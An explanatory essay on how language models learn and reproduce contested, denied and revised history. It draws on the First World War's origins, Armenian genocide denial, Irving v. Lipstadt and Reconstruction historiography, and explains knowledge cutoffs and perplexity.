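# How Language Models Represent Contested History

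## Contested, denied and revised history, and how a model learns it

A language model is a computer program that produces text a word or part of a word at a time, after training on a very large collection of documents. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot run on language models, and people ask them about the past much as they would consult an encyclopedia or a search engine. Most such questions have an answer that nobody disputes. The harder ones concern events that historians still argue over, that a government or a movement denies, or that historians now describe differently than their predecessors did. To judge a model's answer to such a question, a reader needs to know some historiography (the body of historical writing on a subject, and the study of how that writing has changed) and have some idea of how the model produced the answer.

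### Dispute, denial and revision

The argument over who caused the First World War began with the war. Historians largely agree on the outline of events in the summer of 1914. An assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne; a month later Austria-Hungary, with a promise of German support, declared war on Serbia; within another week Germany, Russia, France and Britain were fighting too. Historians disagree about how to divide the responsibility. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spread it across the powers and criticised the French president and the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey. Thomas Otte, in *July Crisis* (2014), found recklessness mainly in Vienna and Berlin and thought Grey sincere in trying to keep the peace. Annika Mombauer, who reviewed the books published around the centenary in *Guilt or Responsibility?* (2015), holds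 Germany more responsible than the other powers, though not solely responsible. Clark and Otte nonetheless agree that no single country should carry most of the blame, as William Mulligan points out in 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016).

This event is contested in the strict sense, because competent historians using accepted methods reach different conclusions about it. A model that presents one conclusion as correct misleads its reader, and stating only that opinions differ is not much better. The reader needs to know the main positions, who holds them, and what nearly all the historians accept.

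The Turkish state has worked to make the Armenian genocide look like a dispute of the same kind. Every Turkish government since the 1920s has maintained that the Ottoman Empire moved the Armenians for military reasons and did not set out to destroy them. In 2005 the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for an "impartial study by historians" of what happened to them during the First World War. The International Association of Genocide Scholars (2005) replied in an open letter that he might not be fully aware of how much scholarship already existed. Its members had voted unanimously in 1997 to affirm the genocide as fact. In *Scholars Denying Armenian Genocide*, a statement posted in 2019, the association also pointed to Raphael Lemkin, the jurist who coined the word "genocide" in 1944 and used the killing of the Armenians as one of his defining examples.

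That position is denial, the rejection or deliberate distortion of a well-established event by misusing evidence. *Professional Ethics and the Denial of Armenian Genocide* gives an example of how the appearance of debate comes about. A Turkish ambassador wrote to the scholar Robert Jay Lifton to object to a reference to the genocide, and the envelope also contained, by mistake, an internal memorandum from the director of a supposedly non-political research institute. New York University's *Armenian Genocide Denial* project held a public event in 2023 on "How Denial Turns Facts Into Opinions". A model helps turn facts into opinions when it presents the two accounts as if the evidence supported them equally, an error known as false balance. It should state the genocide as established and report the denial as a fact about Turkish politics. Telling denial from honest dissent takes some care,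 and an English court developed tests for it in the libel case *Irving v. Lipstadt*.

Scholarly revision differs from denial and falsification, but the word "revisionist" is used for all of them. In 2003 members of the Bush administration accused critics of the Iraq war of "revisionist history". James McPherson, writing as president of the American Historical Association (2003), objected that revision is "the lifeblood of historical scholarship" and that historians change their accounts because they find new evidence, ask new questions or see the past from a new distance. He also noted that Holocaust deniers had called themselves revisionists in the 1970s. That November the association printed a letter from a reader who found his essay "confused and confusing", since most people take the phrase to mean falsification. The reader had a point about usage, and a model that has learned the word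 from both kinds of writer needs to distinguish scholarly revision from falsification even when they share a label.

Honest revision has greatly changed accounts of what caused the First World War. The victors blamed Germany in the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, but by the 1930s most writers blamed impersonal forces. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Berlin had planned the war. By the 1980s, according to Mombauer, few historians accepted his whole thesis, but most gave Germany the largest share of responsibility. That consensus broke up after 2012. Answers that were sound in 1935 or 1985 are now out of date. Where scholars have changed their minds, a model should give the current account and explain roughly when and why it replaced the old one.

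### One event, several levels

Whole events do not fit neatly into these categories, because a single event contains many claims that do not all have the same standing. The Armenian case raises at least four separate questions.

The deportations and mass killings of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire are established, but historians differ in good faith over how many people died. Estimates commonly run from about 600,000 to 1.5 million, partly because the Ottoman census and the Armenian church counted the pre-war population differently. Historians also disagree about when the killings were planned. Some have argued that the ruling party, the Committee of Union and Progress, planned them well in advance, while more recent historians tend to describe leaders who moved towards extermination under the pressures of war. Historians have revised their account and still debate the timing, but the Turkish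 state's claim that there was no such intention at all remains denial.

Whether to call the killing of the Armenians genocide depends on intent, because the 1948 United Nations convention defines genocide as acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Most historians writing in English call it genocide. Armenians also use the term *Medz Yeghern*, "Great Catastrophe", which has caused political disputes because it is vaguer.

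The sentence "historians disagree about the Armenian genocide" is true if it refers to the death toll but false if it refers to whether the genocide happened. Much denial presents disagreement about the toll as doubt about the event, and a cautious model can do the same without anyone intending it. A model may also make the opposite mistake and, in affirming the event, give a single death toll with more confidence than any demographer would.

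Governments also tampered with the evidence that honest historians of the First World War relied on. In the 1920s the German Foreign Office published more than forty volumes of diplomatic documents in an effort to overturn the "war guilt" clause of the peace treaty. The editors left out some of the Kaiser's more revealing marginal notes, and some of the documents were falsified copies. Other governments followed with their own selections. Harold Temperley, who worked on the British series, admitted, "We cannot, of course, tell the whole truth." With most archives closed, these editions influenced historians more than any other source. Mulligan argues in 1914-1918-online that because the German and French series began in the 1870s, readers looked for the causes of the war more in decades of rivalry than in the decisions of July 1914.

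### Where a model's account of the past is formed

A language model depends even more heavily on other people's selections. People can shape what it produces at four points.

**Pretraining** is the long initial stage in which the model learns to predict text in documents that the developer has gathered, largely from the web. At each word, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. This reduces the sum of −log *p*(next word | preceding words) over the whole collection. The sum does not measure whether the text is true. If seven in ten writers continue a certain phrase with "genocide" and three with "relocation", a model that fitted this text perfectly would give the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. These probabilities would be the same whether the three writers were historians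 or press officers.

In practice models do better than that example suggests, since the surrounding words carry clues about who is writing. But one of those clues is the language of the question. *Same question, different history* (2026) examined how models assign credit for inventions that several nations claim. Claimants received more credit when the question was in their own language, and this advantage was concentrated among the less powerful claimants. The paper attributes it to how often the claimant's name and the invention appear together in text in that language. Much of the training text is also collective memory, the shared past that gives a group its identity. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025) notes that collective memory need not agree with what professional historians have established.

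Developers influence pretraining directly by choosing, filtering and weighting the documents. Anyone who publishes on a large scale influences it indirectly, including news agencies, governments and volunteer encyclopedia editors. These editors have fought over how much weight to give each source, as in the articles on the Holocaust in Poland. The training text also has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which it contains little or nothing. On some subjects, such as Reconstruction after the American Civil War, the version the model has learned best may be much older than the cutoff.

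In **post-training**, the developer trains the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers by people or other models. The model then more often gives the kinds of answer that raters prefer. Its tone, refusals and hedging come largely from this stage. A general preference for "balanced" answers on controversial subjects would suit the debate over the causes of the war in 1914, but it would produce false balance on the Armenian genocide. Developers and the people who write their rating guidelines have the most direct control over this stage, and governments can press them to use it. If the developer releases the model for download, anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain it.

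**Standing instructions** come from the operator, the company or institution that runs a particular product, which may or may not be the model's developer. The operator writes a text, usually called a system prompt, that the software places before every conversation, normally hidden from the user. A museum could use it to limit a chatbot to the museum's own collection. A state broadcaster could use it to tell the same model to write "relocation" wherever it would have written "genocide". Operators can change these instructions, or reverse the change, in minutes without retraining the model.

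When a user asks a question, **retrieval** software searches the web or a chosen collection and copies passages into the model's input before the model answers. This can make up for outdated or sparse training data, but it can also bring in bad material. FactCheckArmenia.com, for instance, looks like a fact-checking site but publishes genocide denial. Search companies influence retrieval through their rankings, website owners by blocking or admitting search software, governments by removing pages, and operators by choosing the collection. The Forward quotes a UNESCO report's warning that an AI limited to a few vetted sources on the Holocaust may disrupt understanding of the past "by oversimplifying".

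A user who gets a poor answer usually can't tell which of these produced it. Some rough checks are possible, though none is conclusive. Asking in another language may expose a skew in the training text. Turning off web search shows what the model produces without search results. Trying the same model in another company's product shows how it answers under different instructions.

### A custodian that keeps no records

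A language model selects from what others have written about history, condenses it, and repeats the result to a very large number of people. In that sense it can be called a custodian of history, although it keeps no documents. *Same question, different history* compares the model to a monument or a national holiday and calls it an "automated, multilingual memory institution", but one with "no plaque announcing whose memory is being consulted".

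It is harder to say how many people consult chatbots about history. About half of US adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,119 people in February 2026 for *Americans and AI* (2026). The largest study of what people discuss with chatbots, *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes and Spielman, 2025), used software to summarise and classify 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. "Society, culture, and history" ranked fifth among the topics, according to *Microsoft study shows people use AI very differently at different times*. That rank doesn't show what share of conversations fell into the category, which also covers much besides history.

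Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the complete chat histories of 300 users and found "Politics & History" among 40 topics, with questions ranging from historical facts to current politics. Sixty per cent of these users preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information. The study included only habitual users, with at least 100 conversations each, so this figure is weak evidence about the general public. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* assumes that people increasingly turn to models to learn about historical events, which seems likely, but these numbers do not establish it.

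Like language models, archives and encyclopedias select what to include, and they can mislead. But they give a sceptical reader different evidence to check than a model does.

| | Archive | Online encyclopedia | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Original documents | Summaries by editors | Numbers adjusted to fit text |
| How to check a claim | Read the original | Follow the citation | Look elsewhere, or open a retrieved link |
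| Trace of a change | Catalogue and transfer records | A dated log of every edit | Usually none for a single claim |

A University of North Texas library's web archive holds an old copy of Wikipedia's article *Historical revisionism* that quotes McPherson's defence of revision at length. Editors have since reworked the article, and anyone can compare the versions and see who changed what. When a developer replaces a language model, the new one may answer questions about revisionism differently, but no log lists the differences, and the old answers survive only where users saved them. Downloadable models are a partial exception, because anyone who kept the earlier version can still run it and compare.

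Some institutions are trying to combine the two kinds of custodian by having a model answer questions from an archive. *The Living Library* (2026) describes a chatbot for the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library that composes new answers from historical texts. Earlier museum installations replayed recorded human speech, so they could not invent answers, but visitors could hear only what someone had recorded. The chatbot can take any question, but it can also invent answers, and errors in the scanned text carry over into the index it searches. *Lighthouse* (2026) describes a similar system for civil rights archives that links the chatbot's responses to primary sources. The paper expects history teachers to have students check the chatbot's answers against those sources and published scholarship, and not to let the chatbot serve as the main interpreter of either.

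## Irving v. Lipstadt: how a court told denial from honest revision

The British writer David Irving had published more than thirty books, most of them about the Second World War, when he sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt for libel. In *Denying the Holocaust* (1993) she had called him "one of the most dangerous spokespersons for Holocaust denial" and accused him of distorting evidence to suit his politics. The passages he objected to filled at most five pages. He complained to her British publisher, Penguin, in November 1995 and issued a writ in September 1996, according to World of Books, which sells the printed judgment. Mr Justice Charles Gray heard the case without a jury between January and March 2000. Irving, who represented himself, lost on 11 April.

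English law presumes that a defamatory statement is untrue, so Irving had to show only that the passages would make an ordinary reader think worse of him. Lipstadt and Penguin then had to prove that the passages were substantially true. In the United States, as the Jewish Virtual Library explains, Irving would have had to prove that Lipstadt had recklessly disregarded the truth. Because she had accused him of distorting history deliberately, the defence also had to show that his errors were deliberate. In *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited* (Gray, 2000), the judge required stronger evidence than usual on this point because the charge was so grave.

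To meet that burden, the defence checked Irving's footnotes unusually thoroughly. Penguin's research cost £2.5 million and took about four years, according to *Past Imperfect* (Schneider, 2001), a note on the case in the Yale Law Journal. Five academic experts wrote more than two thousand pages of reports. Richard Evans, a Cambridge historian of modern Germany, followed Irving's references back to the documents to establish whether Irving had used his sources honestly, particularly where they concerned Hitler. Robert Jan van Pelt, a professor of architecture and an authority on Auschwitz, set out the evidence that the Nazis had built and used gas chambers there.

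### The dead of Dresden

The defence also used Irving's account of the bombing of Dresden, which Lipstadt's book does not mention, as an example of how he worked. British and American aircraft bombed the city between 13 and 15 February 1945. Irving first published his book on the raids in 1963, and for years he put the number of dead at 135,000, based on one former official's word. In 1966 he added that the documents suggested up to 250,000. The higher number came from a typed sheet that purported to be a copy of a police order of March 1945, *Tagesbefehl* (Order of the Day) No. 47. It listed 202,040 dead and gave an expected final total of 250,000.

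Irving had good reason to distrust the order. In 1963 he had called it "spurious", and he knew that Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, had spread inflated figures. When he obtained his copy in November 1964, Dresden's city archivist told him that it was an obvious forgery. Within weeks Irving urged the Provost of Coventry Cathedral to display the text in large type at an exhibition, and assured him that he had no doubt it was authentic. In January 1965 the doctor Irving had named as his source wrote that he had only heard the numbers third hand. In February Theo Miller, who had kept the register of bodies for the city's clearing staff, wrote that he had recorded about 30,000. Irving never mentioned Miller in print, and when asked why in court, he suggested that Miller might have been fantasising.

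Genuine police reports then came to light that recorded 18,375 dead by 10 March 1945 and predicted a total of 25,000. Irving publicised them in a letter to The Times in 1966, for which Gray gave him credit, but he also told his Italian publisher not to attach much importance to them. In 1977 the historian Götz Bergander obtained a copy of the real order from a police reservist who had typed it out. It gave 20,204 dead and an expected 25,000. Evans concluded that someone had added a zero to each figure.

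Irving kept giving inflated totals for the Dresden dead. On television in 1991 he said that 25,000 people might have been killed at Auschwitz and that "we killed five times that number in Dresden in one night". The comparison shows why the Dresden figure mattered to him, since a higher toll there made the Nazi crimes look smaller. Gray found that no responsible historian would have made such estimates in the 1990s, and put the true toll at between 25,000 and 30,000. But Gray rejected the defence's complaint about Irving's use of a government statistician's estimate, and was not prepared to find that Irving had invented a report to the Red Cross.

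In November 2004, Dresden's mayor convened a panel of historians. They searched city archives, cemetery records, official registries and court files, and compared them with published reports and witness accounts, as The Local reported. The Local's *Historians lower death toll in Dresden bombing* (2008) gave their interim result as 18,000 established deaths and a maximum of 25,000. The panel's final report, Neutzner, Schönherr and colleagues' *Abschlussbericht der Historikerkommission zu den Luftangriffen auf Dresden* (2010), kept that maximum. This was revision in the ordinary scholarly sense, because the historians used the records to reduce a death toll that even the lower estimates had often put at 35,000. The old figures still circulate, and the German broadcaster DW has corrected posts on X, including one from January 2025, that put the dead at 100,000 or more. The training data of a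 language model trained on the web will therefore include both sets of figures.

### The Leuchter report

Until 1988 Irving accepted that the Nazis had gassed Jews at Auschwitz, and the 1977 edition of his *Hitler's War* refers to it several times. He changed his mind in Toronto, where he went to testify for Ernst Zündel, a publisher on trial for a pamphlet that questioned whether six million Jews had died. Zündel's defence had hired Fred Leuchter, who advised American prisons on execution equipment and had no formal professional qualifications. Leuchter had taken 31 samples of brick and plaster from the crematoria at Auschwitz, and one control sample from a chamber where the camp staff had used cyanide to delouse clothing. A laboratory found 1,050 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram in the control sample, no more than 9 in any of the others, and none in some.

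Leuchter argued that the walls of a real gas chamber should have held at least as much residue as those of a delousing chamber, because he wrongly believed that killing people takes at least as much gas as killing lice. He assumed a concentration of about 3,200 parts per million or higher, but around 300 is enough to kill a human being. Fumigating clothes takes far more, by a factor of 22 according to Gray. The low readings were therefore not evidence against gassing. Several of Leuchter's other objections relied on the same mistake, including his claims that the ventilation was too weak for so much gas and that the gas would have contaminated the sewers.

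Leuchter's sampling was also faulty. Cyanide penetrates brick to a depth of less than the width of a human hair, but he had supplied lumps as big as a thumb or a fist. The laboratory had to crush them, which diluted any trace on the surface. In 1990 a forensic institute in Cracow tested the site with a more suitable method. It found cyanide compounds in the delousing rooms and in the gas chambers, and none in a control sample from elsewhere in the camp. The clean control sample ruled out a single fumigation of the whole site as the source of the residue.

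Irving published Leuchter's report in 1989 with a foreword that described forensic chemistry as "an exact science". A correspondent sent him a reasoned rebuttal later that year, and he acknowledged that it had some force. He kept to Leuchter's conclusion for another decade, then agreed under cross-examination that the report was fundamentally flawed. By then he was relying mainly on the absence of visible holes in the collapsed roof of one gas chamber. He had taken up that argument only in late 1998, and the defence pointed out that it therefore could not have been the basis of his earlier denials.

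Van Pelt's case did not depend on chemistry. He showed that in late 1942 the camp's draughtsmen had redrawn a crematorium so that a door to the morgue opened outwards and a staircase, which living people would need, replaced the slide for corpses. An order from March 1943 asked for a gas-tight door with a spyhole. Irving answered that the room had been used either to disinfect clothing and corpses or as an air-raid shelter. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, later repeated the disinfection claim. But fumigating objects requires no spyhole, and the SS barracks were a mile and a half away, too far for a shelter to be useful. Gray admitted that the documents were few, that some witnesses had exaggerated and that the photographs were hard to read. He was persuaded because drawings, letters and testimony of different origins agreed with one another.

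### Errors in one direction

Honest historians sometimes misread documents. If their mistakes about Hitler fell at random, about half would favour him, and ten mistakes would all favour him only about once in a thousand times (1 in 2¹⁰). The defence examined some eighteen episodes in Irving's writing on Hitler and the Jews, and Mr Justice Gray upheld most of the criticisms. He had seen no instance where Irving made a mistake that counted against Hitler.

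This is less conclusive than the arithmetic suggests, because one author's mistakes are not independent of each other and the defence chose the episodes. More seriously, a sincere admirer of Hitler might also err consistently in Hitler's favour. One-sidedness is therefore good evidence against carelessness but weaker evidence against honest prejudice, and Gray did not rely on it alone.

Gray also considered what Irving knew at the time. On Dresden, Irving had the archivist's warning and Miller's letters, and still presented the forgery as genuine. Irving said he had left out one witness's testimony about Hitler's 1924 trial because it was too long, but it ran to five pages. He also applied different standards to different documents. He dismissed a letter on the capacity of the Auschwitz ovens as a forgery, although two separate archives held copies, but accepted the Dresden sheet, which had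 no stamp or signature. Gray took account of Irving's antisemitic speeches and dealings with neo-Nazi groups as evidence of motive. Gray concluded that "for the most part the falsification of the historical record was deliberate".

### Seven questions for a text

Gray measured Irving against what an "objective historian" would have done, but he never listed the requirements. Schneider drew seven from his criticisms and Evans's report. She preferred the term "conscientious historian", because a historian can hold strong opinions and still weigh evidence fairly. Her criteria are easy to turn into questions.

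| Question | Irving's failure | What a model needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text treat its sources with due caution? | Relied on crime statistics from an enthusiastic Nazi | The text, and some knowledge of who the source was |
| Does it give reasons for rejecting contrary evidence? | Preferred Hitler's adjutants to Goebbels's diary and police telegrams | The text, for evidence it mentions; the archive for what it omits |
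| Does it use evidence even-handedly? | Cited an order against mass shootings at Riga, but not that it covered only shootings "on that scale" | The archive |
| Does it label speculation? | Presented Himmler's notes as proof that Hitler had forbidden a general killing of Jews | The text, if it quotes its evidence |
| Does it translate and quote accurately? | Printed "Jews are to stay" where the German said "have to stay" | The original document |
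| Does it test welcome and unwelcome documents equally? | Accepted the forged Dresden order | The text, to spot uneven doubt; the archive, to settle authenticity |
| Does it consider why people in the past said what they said? | Ignored Hitler's motives in talks with the Hungarian and Romanian leaders | The text and general knowledge |

A model working from the text alone could detect an unlabelled guess, or a writer who doubts only the witnesses he dislikes, but not the omission at Riga or the mistranslation, which show only when the text is compared with the original. Retrieval would help if the original were online and the model opened it.

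The Dresden sheet shows how much a reader can check without an archive. Its stated purpose was to counter wild rumours, but Evans pointed out that the rumours had never put the death toll above 200,000. He also noted that similar raids on German cities had killed between 1 and 3.3 per cent of the population, whereas a toll of 250,000 in Dresden would have meant 20 to 30 per cent. A model could make both checks, and they justify strong suspicion, but proof required the police reports and the reservist's copy.

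A text may pass the checks a model can make and still be dishonest. Schneider notes that Holocaust deniers have long imitated academic form, including footnotes, and that Irving had reputable publishers and favourable reviews. Models may do well on Irving simply because so many people have written about his trial, whereas they would have no court judgment to draw on for an obscure author.

### What the criteria allow, and what a court should decide

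The seven criteria concern method, so a historian who overturns an accepted account with sound evidence can satisfy all of them. Schneider wanted judges to use them to admit testimony. She cites a case about the Virginia Military Institute in which the judge apparently disregarded an expert on women's history because he belonged to a profeminist group. Under her standard, the judge would have needed to find errors in the expert's work to disregard him. She also considers the objection that the criteria favour established views, since Irving was the outsider and lost. She answers that judges should apply them just as strictly to traditional accounts. American courts hearing Indian cases, for example, have tended to prefer government records, although the officials who wrote them often had misconduct to hide.

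Denial also depends on what a writer claims. Gray used a list from Evans of what deniers typically assert: that there was no gassing on any significant scale, that there was no policy of extermination, that the dead did not run into millions, and that the Holocaust is largely a wartime myth. He accepted that merely questioning aspects of the Holocaust does not make someone a denier. The defence accepted that it could not fault Irving for denying an event unless a competent historian would have seen that the evidence was against him. A model needs to judge both method and claims, because a careless book about Dresden may fail several of the criteria for method without denying anything. A single bad footnote proves very little. After the verdict, the retired diplomatic historian Donald Cameron Watt suggested that no historian's work could survive such an examination. Evans replied that Irving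 stood out for the pattern of his errors.

Many people were uneasy that a court had examined these questions at all. Gray said at the outset that it was not his function to find what had happened under the Nazis: "That is a task for historians." The Nation's *History and the Holocaust* called this a "pretext" and said the trial had been about history throughout. The judgment gives that criticism some support. Gray's formal question was whether a fair-minded historian would have had serious cause to doubt the gas chambers, but he could hardly answer it without assessing the evidence for them, and he wrote that he had "made findings" that the Nazis gassed hundreds of thousands of Jews at Auschwitz.

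Courts are also poorly placed to do historical research, because a judge sees only what the parties bring. Irving claimed that a chemist, Germar Rudolf, had replicated Leuchter's results. Nobody produced Rudolf's report at the trial, so Gray said he could not assess it, whereas a historian would have found and read it. Lawyers' needs also distort testimony. Schachtman's *Courting Clio* quotes Jonathan Martin's argument that trials push historians towards "compressed and categorical" accounts. *Past in the Making* observes that the border between revisionism and denial is unstable and that law often determines where it falls, most directly in countries where denial is a crime.

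A model can therefore cite the judgment with confidence on how Irving treated his sources, which is what the court had to decide. If someone asks whether there were gas chambers at Auschwitz, the model should answer from the building records, the testimony and the work of historians, including what they have found since 2000.

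## Reconstruction after the American Civil War: how a knowledge cutoff freezes a dispute

A model that answers from historians' work can be only as accurate as that work, and most American historians were wrong about Reconstruction for about half a century. Reconstruction lasted from 1865 to 1877, after the Civil War had ended slavery. In those years, Congress made the defeated Southern states write new constitutions and let black men vote. Black men won public office across the South for the first time, mostly in alliance with white Republicans. White Democrats then regained control of one state after another, partly through organised violence, and in 1877 the federal government stopped protecting the last Republican governments in the South.

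### The Dunning School and Du Bois

From about 1900 until the 1930s, the leading authorities on the period were William Archibald Dunning of Columbia University and the students who wrote histories of individual states under him. The Dunning School argued that vindictive Radical Republicans in Congress forced black suffrage on the South. In their view, the freed slaves were unfit to vote or govern, and corrupt Northern newcomers used them to plunder the states until white Southerners restored decent government. Dunning and his students were trained historians who worked in archives. Some also drew lessons for their own day. William Roy Smith, a former student of Dunning's, argued in 1914 that it had been necessary to take the vote away from black Southerners.

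W. E. B. Du Bois, a black scholar with a Harvard doctorate, answered them in "Reconstruction and Its Benefits", which the American Historical Review published in July 1910. He credited the Reconstruction governments with wider democracy, free public schools and new social legislation. His best evidence was that the Democrats who had denounced these governments kept many of their laws, in some cases for decades. South Carolina kept its 1868 constitution until 1895, and Virginia its 1870 constitution until 1902.

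Du Bois went much further in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935). He argued that enslaved people had helped to decide the war by leaving the plantations, which he called a general strike, and that Reconstruction was working people's attempt at democracy, which property owners defeated. In the last chapter, *The Propaganda of History*, he charged historians with falsifying the facts "because the nation was ashamed". He cited a study by Helen Boardman, who had found that school textbooks taught that black people were ignorant, lazy, dishonest and to blame for bad government. He sorted his bibliography by how fairly each author treated black people, with one heading for "Propaganda" and another for government reports.

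Du Bois's 1910 essay had little effect on teaching or scholarship outside the black colleges, according to Eric Foner in *Black Reconstruction: An Introduction*, and the American Historical Review did not review his 1935 book. Du Bois had predicted part of the reason for this neglect. He warned of injustice from "the intense feeling of the South and the conciliatory spirit of the North", in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Confederate "Heritage" Month 2016, April 11* (2016). Polatsek (2023), in *The Atlanta Connection*, likewise connects the Dunning School's national success with white Americans' wish to reconcile North and South. According to Foner, the alleged "horrors" of Reconstruction also served as one ideological pillar of Jim Crow, the South's system of racial segregation.

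Editors helped keep the other side out of print. According to Library of America's *W.E.B. Du Bois (1868–1963)*, the Encyclopædia Britannica commissioned an article from Du Bois on black American history in the late 1920s, then cut every reference to Reconstruction, and he withdrew it. Historians had some scholarly grounds to criticize his 1935 book, which relied heavily on published reports and other people's research and used Marxist terms that many readers found forced. But those criticisms do not explain historians' silence in 1910, when he had pointed to constitutions and statutes that anyone could look up.

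Historians largely abandoned the older account between the 1940s and the 1960s. Howard Beale called for the history of Reconstruction to be rewritten in 1940, and John Hope Franklin and Kenneth Stampp published new general histories in 1961 and 1965. Franklin, who was black, surveyed the dispute in his December 1979 presidential address to the American Historical Association, published as *Mirror for Americans* (1980). Foner, who taught at Columbia, as Dunning had, published *Reconstruction: America's Unfinished Revolution* in 1988. The book treats the freed people as the central actors and is still the standard history.

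### New evidence, new questions and new values

Historians changed their account of Reconstruction partly by finding new documents and correcting mistakes, but much of the change happened in other ways. The change would be easier for a language model to represent if it had consisted only of such corrections.

| Dunning School claim | Present view | What changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black officeholders were illiterate | Most of those whose education is known could read and write | New evidence, including Foner's 1993 directory of some 1,500 officials |
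| Black politicians ruled the South | They had a majority in one legislative chamber, South Carolina's lower house, and no state elected a black governor | Nothing new: the record was public at the time |
| The governments were exceptionally corrupt | Corruption was real, but Northern cities had plenty of it in the same years | A comparison that earlier writers had not made |
| Giving black men the vote was the great mistake | Failing to protect their vote was the great mistake | Values, and the rejection of a false belief about race |

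Even the new evidence came mostly from old documents. The files of the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that dealt with former slaves, had been in government hands since the 1870s. They contain letters, labour contracts and complaints from freed people, whom Du Bois called the chief witness that historians had kept out of court. Historians began to use these files heavily once they thought freed people's testimony mattered. Black researchers also had trouble using Southern collections. In 1939 the state archive in Raleigh put Franklin in a separate room from the white readers. The opening of Soviet archives is a more familiar cause of revision, because it gave historians documents that the state had locked away.

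Historians can also revise an account by asking a different question. In 2005 Jacquelyn Dowd Hall argued for a "long" civil rights movement that began well before the 1950s. *Lighthouse*, which describes an assistant for searching South Carolina archives, says the earlier start matters partly because several of the most important court cases in the South arose in that state in the late 1940s, and a narrower story tends to leave them out.

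The last row of the table is the awkward one. Foner notes that for Du Bois Reconstruction was tragic "not because it was attempted, but because it failed". Claude Bowers meant the opposite when he titled his 1929 bestseller *The Tragic Era*. No document could have settled which of them used the word properly. But the Dunning School's verdict also depended on the false factual claim that black people were by nature incapable of self-government. A model should therefore state the corrected facts as facts, and also say that the overall judgment changed partly because historians came to value black citizenship.

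### Finding the version a model has learned best

A knowledge cutoff can matter even though the dispute over Reconstruction took place decades before anyone built a chatbot. The stated cutoff does not show which version of a subject the model has learned best.

Researchers can estimate that with **perplexity**, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The text is first split into *N* tokens, which are words or parts of words, and then

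perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁) ),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. This is the quantity that pretraining reduces, averaged per token and converted back from logarithms. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A text that closely matches the training data usually gets a low score.

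Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff". To measure it, they collected monthly copies of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and computed a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each copy. For each month they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of scores and averaged the rest. They then rescaled the averages so that the lowest month became 0 and the highest became 1. The month at 0 is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The curve often has a broad bottom, so the result is better read as a period than as an exact date.

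The method gave the expected result for models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The Pile contains a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and the curves fell sharply at that month. RedPajama's training data included a 2023 copy, but its model best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for passages resembling each article and matched each passage to the monthly version it most resembled. Over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023. Most of it had arrived through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A 2023 crawl collects whatever is online that year, including other websites' copies of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it missed copies that differed only in their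 spacing or citation numbers. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded wikipedia.org altogether, but old Wikipedia text still got in from other sites.

The Pile did not have this problem because it contained relatively little crawled text and its makers had deliberately included the Wikipedia copy three times. When the researchers tested a model trained on a version of the Pile without those repeats, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

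Those models are small and old, but newer models that outsiders can test still show the gap. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on several of them. Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, best predicted Wikipedia as of May 2019. OLMo 2, whose data ends in the same month, best predicted the version from autumn 2018. Across 13 models, the dates estimated from perplexity missed the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average. The paper treats this as error and proposes a better way to date the end of the data, which is to give the model the words "In 2021 there" and see whether it continues with "was" or "will". This method came within about ten months. But a Wikipedia article's effective cutoff was not meant to date the newest text. The 2.71 years is a close estimate of how far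 a model's knowledge of a subject lags behind the end of its training data.

A model may also have several cutoffs. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and used a statistical method to find when their accuracy dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with a stated cutoff of January 2025, had two drops. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic did most of the training on text up to early 2023 and added a smaller amount later. But the model also declined to answer 29 per cent of questions in the first period and 47 per cent in the second, so caution learned in post-training may account for some of the fall.

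### Twenty new books among a thousand old ones

Unlike a news or Wikipedia article, an interpretation of the past usually has no date, and its influence on a model depends on how much of the training text supports it. Suppose 1,000 texts give an old account of some event, and historians then publish 20 texts that overturn it, all of equal length. A developer who collects everything the day after the twentieth appears has an up-to-date collection, but the revision makes up only 20/1,020 of it, or about 2 per cent. A model that fitted this collection exactly would follow the revised account about one time in fifty when continuing a neutral sentence that gave no clue about who was writing.

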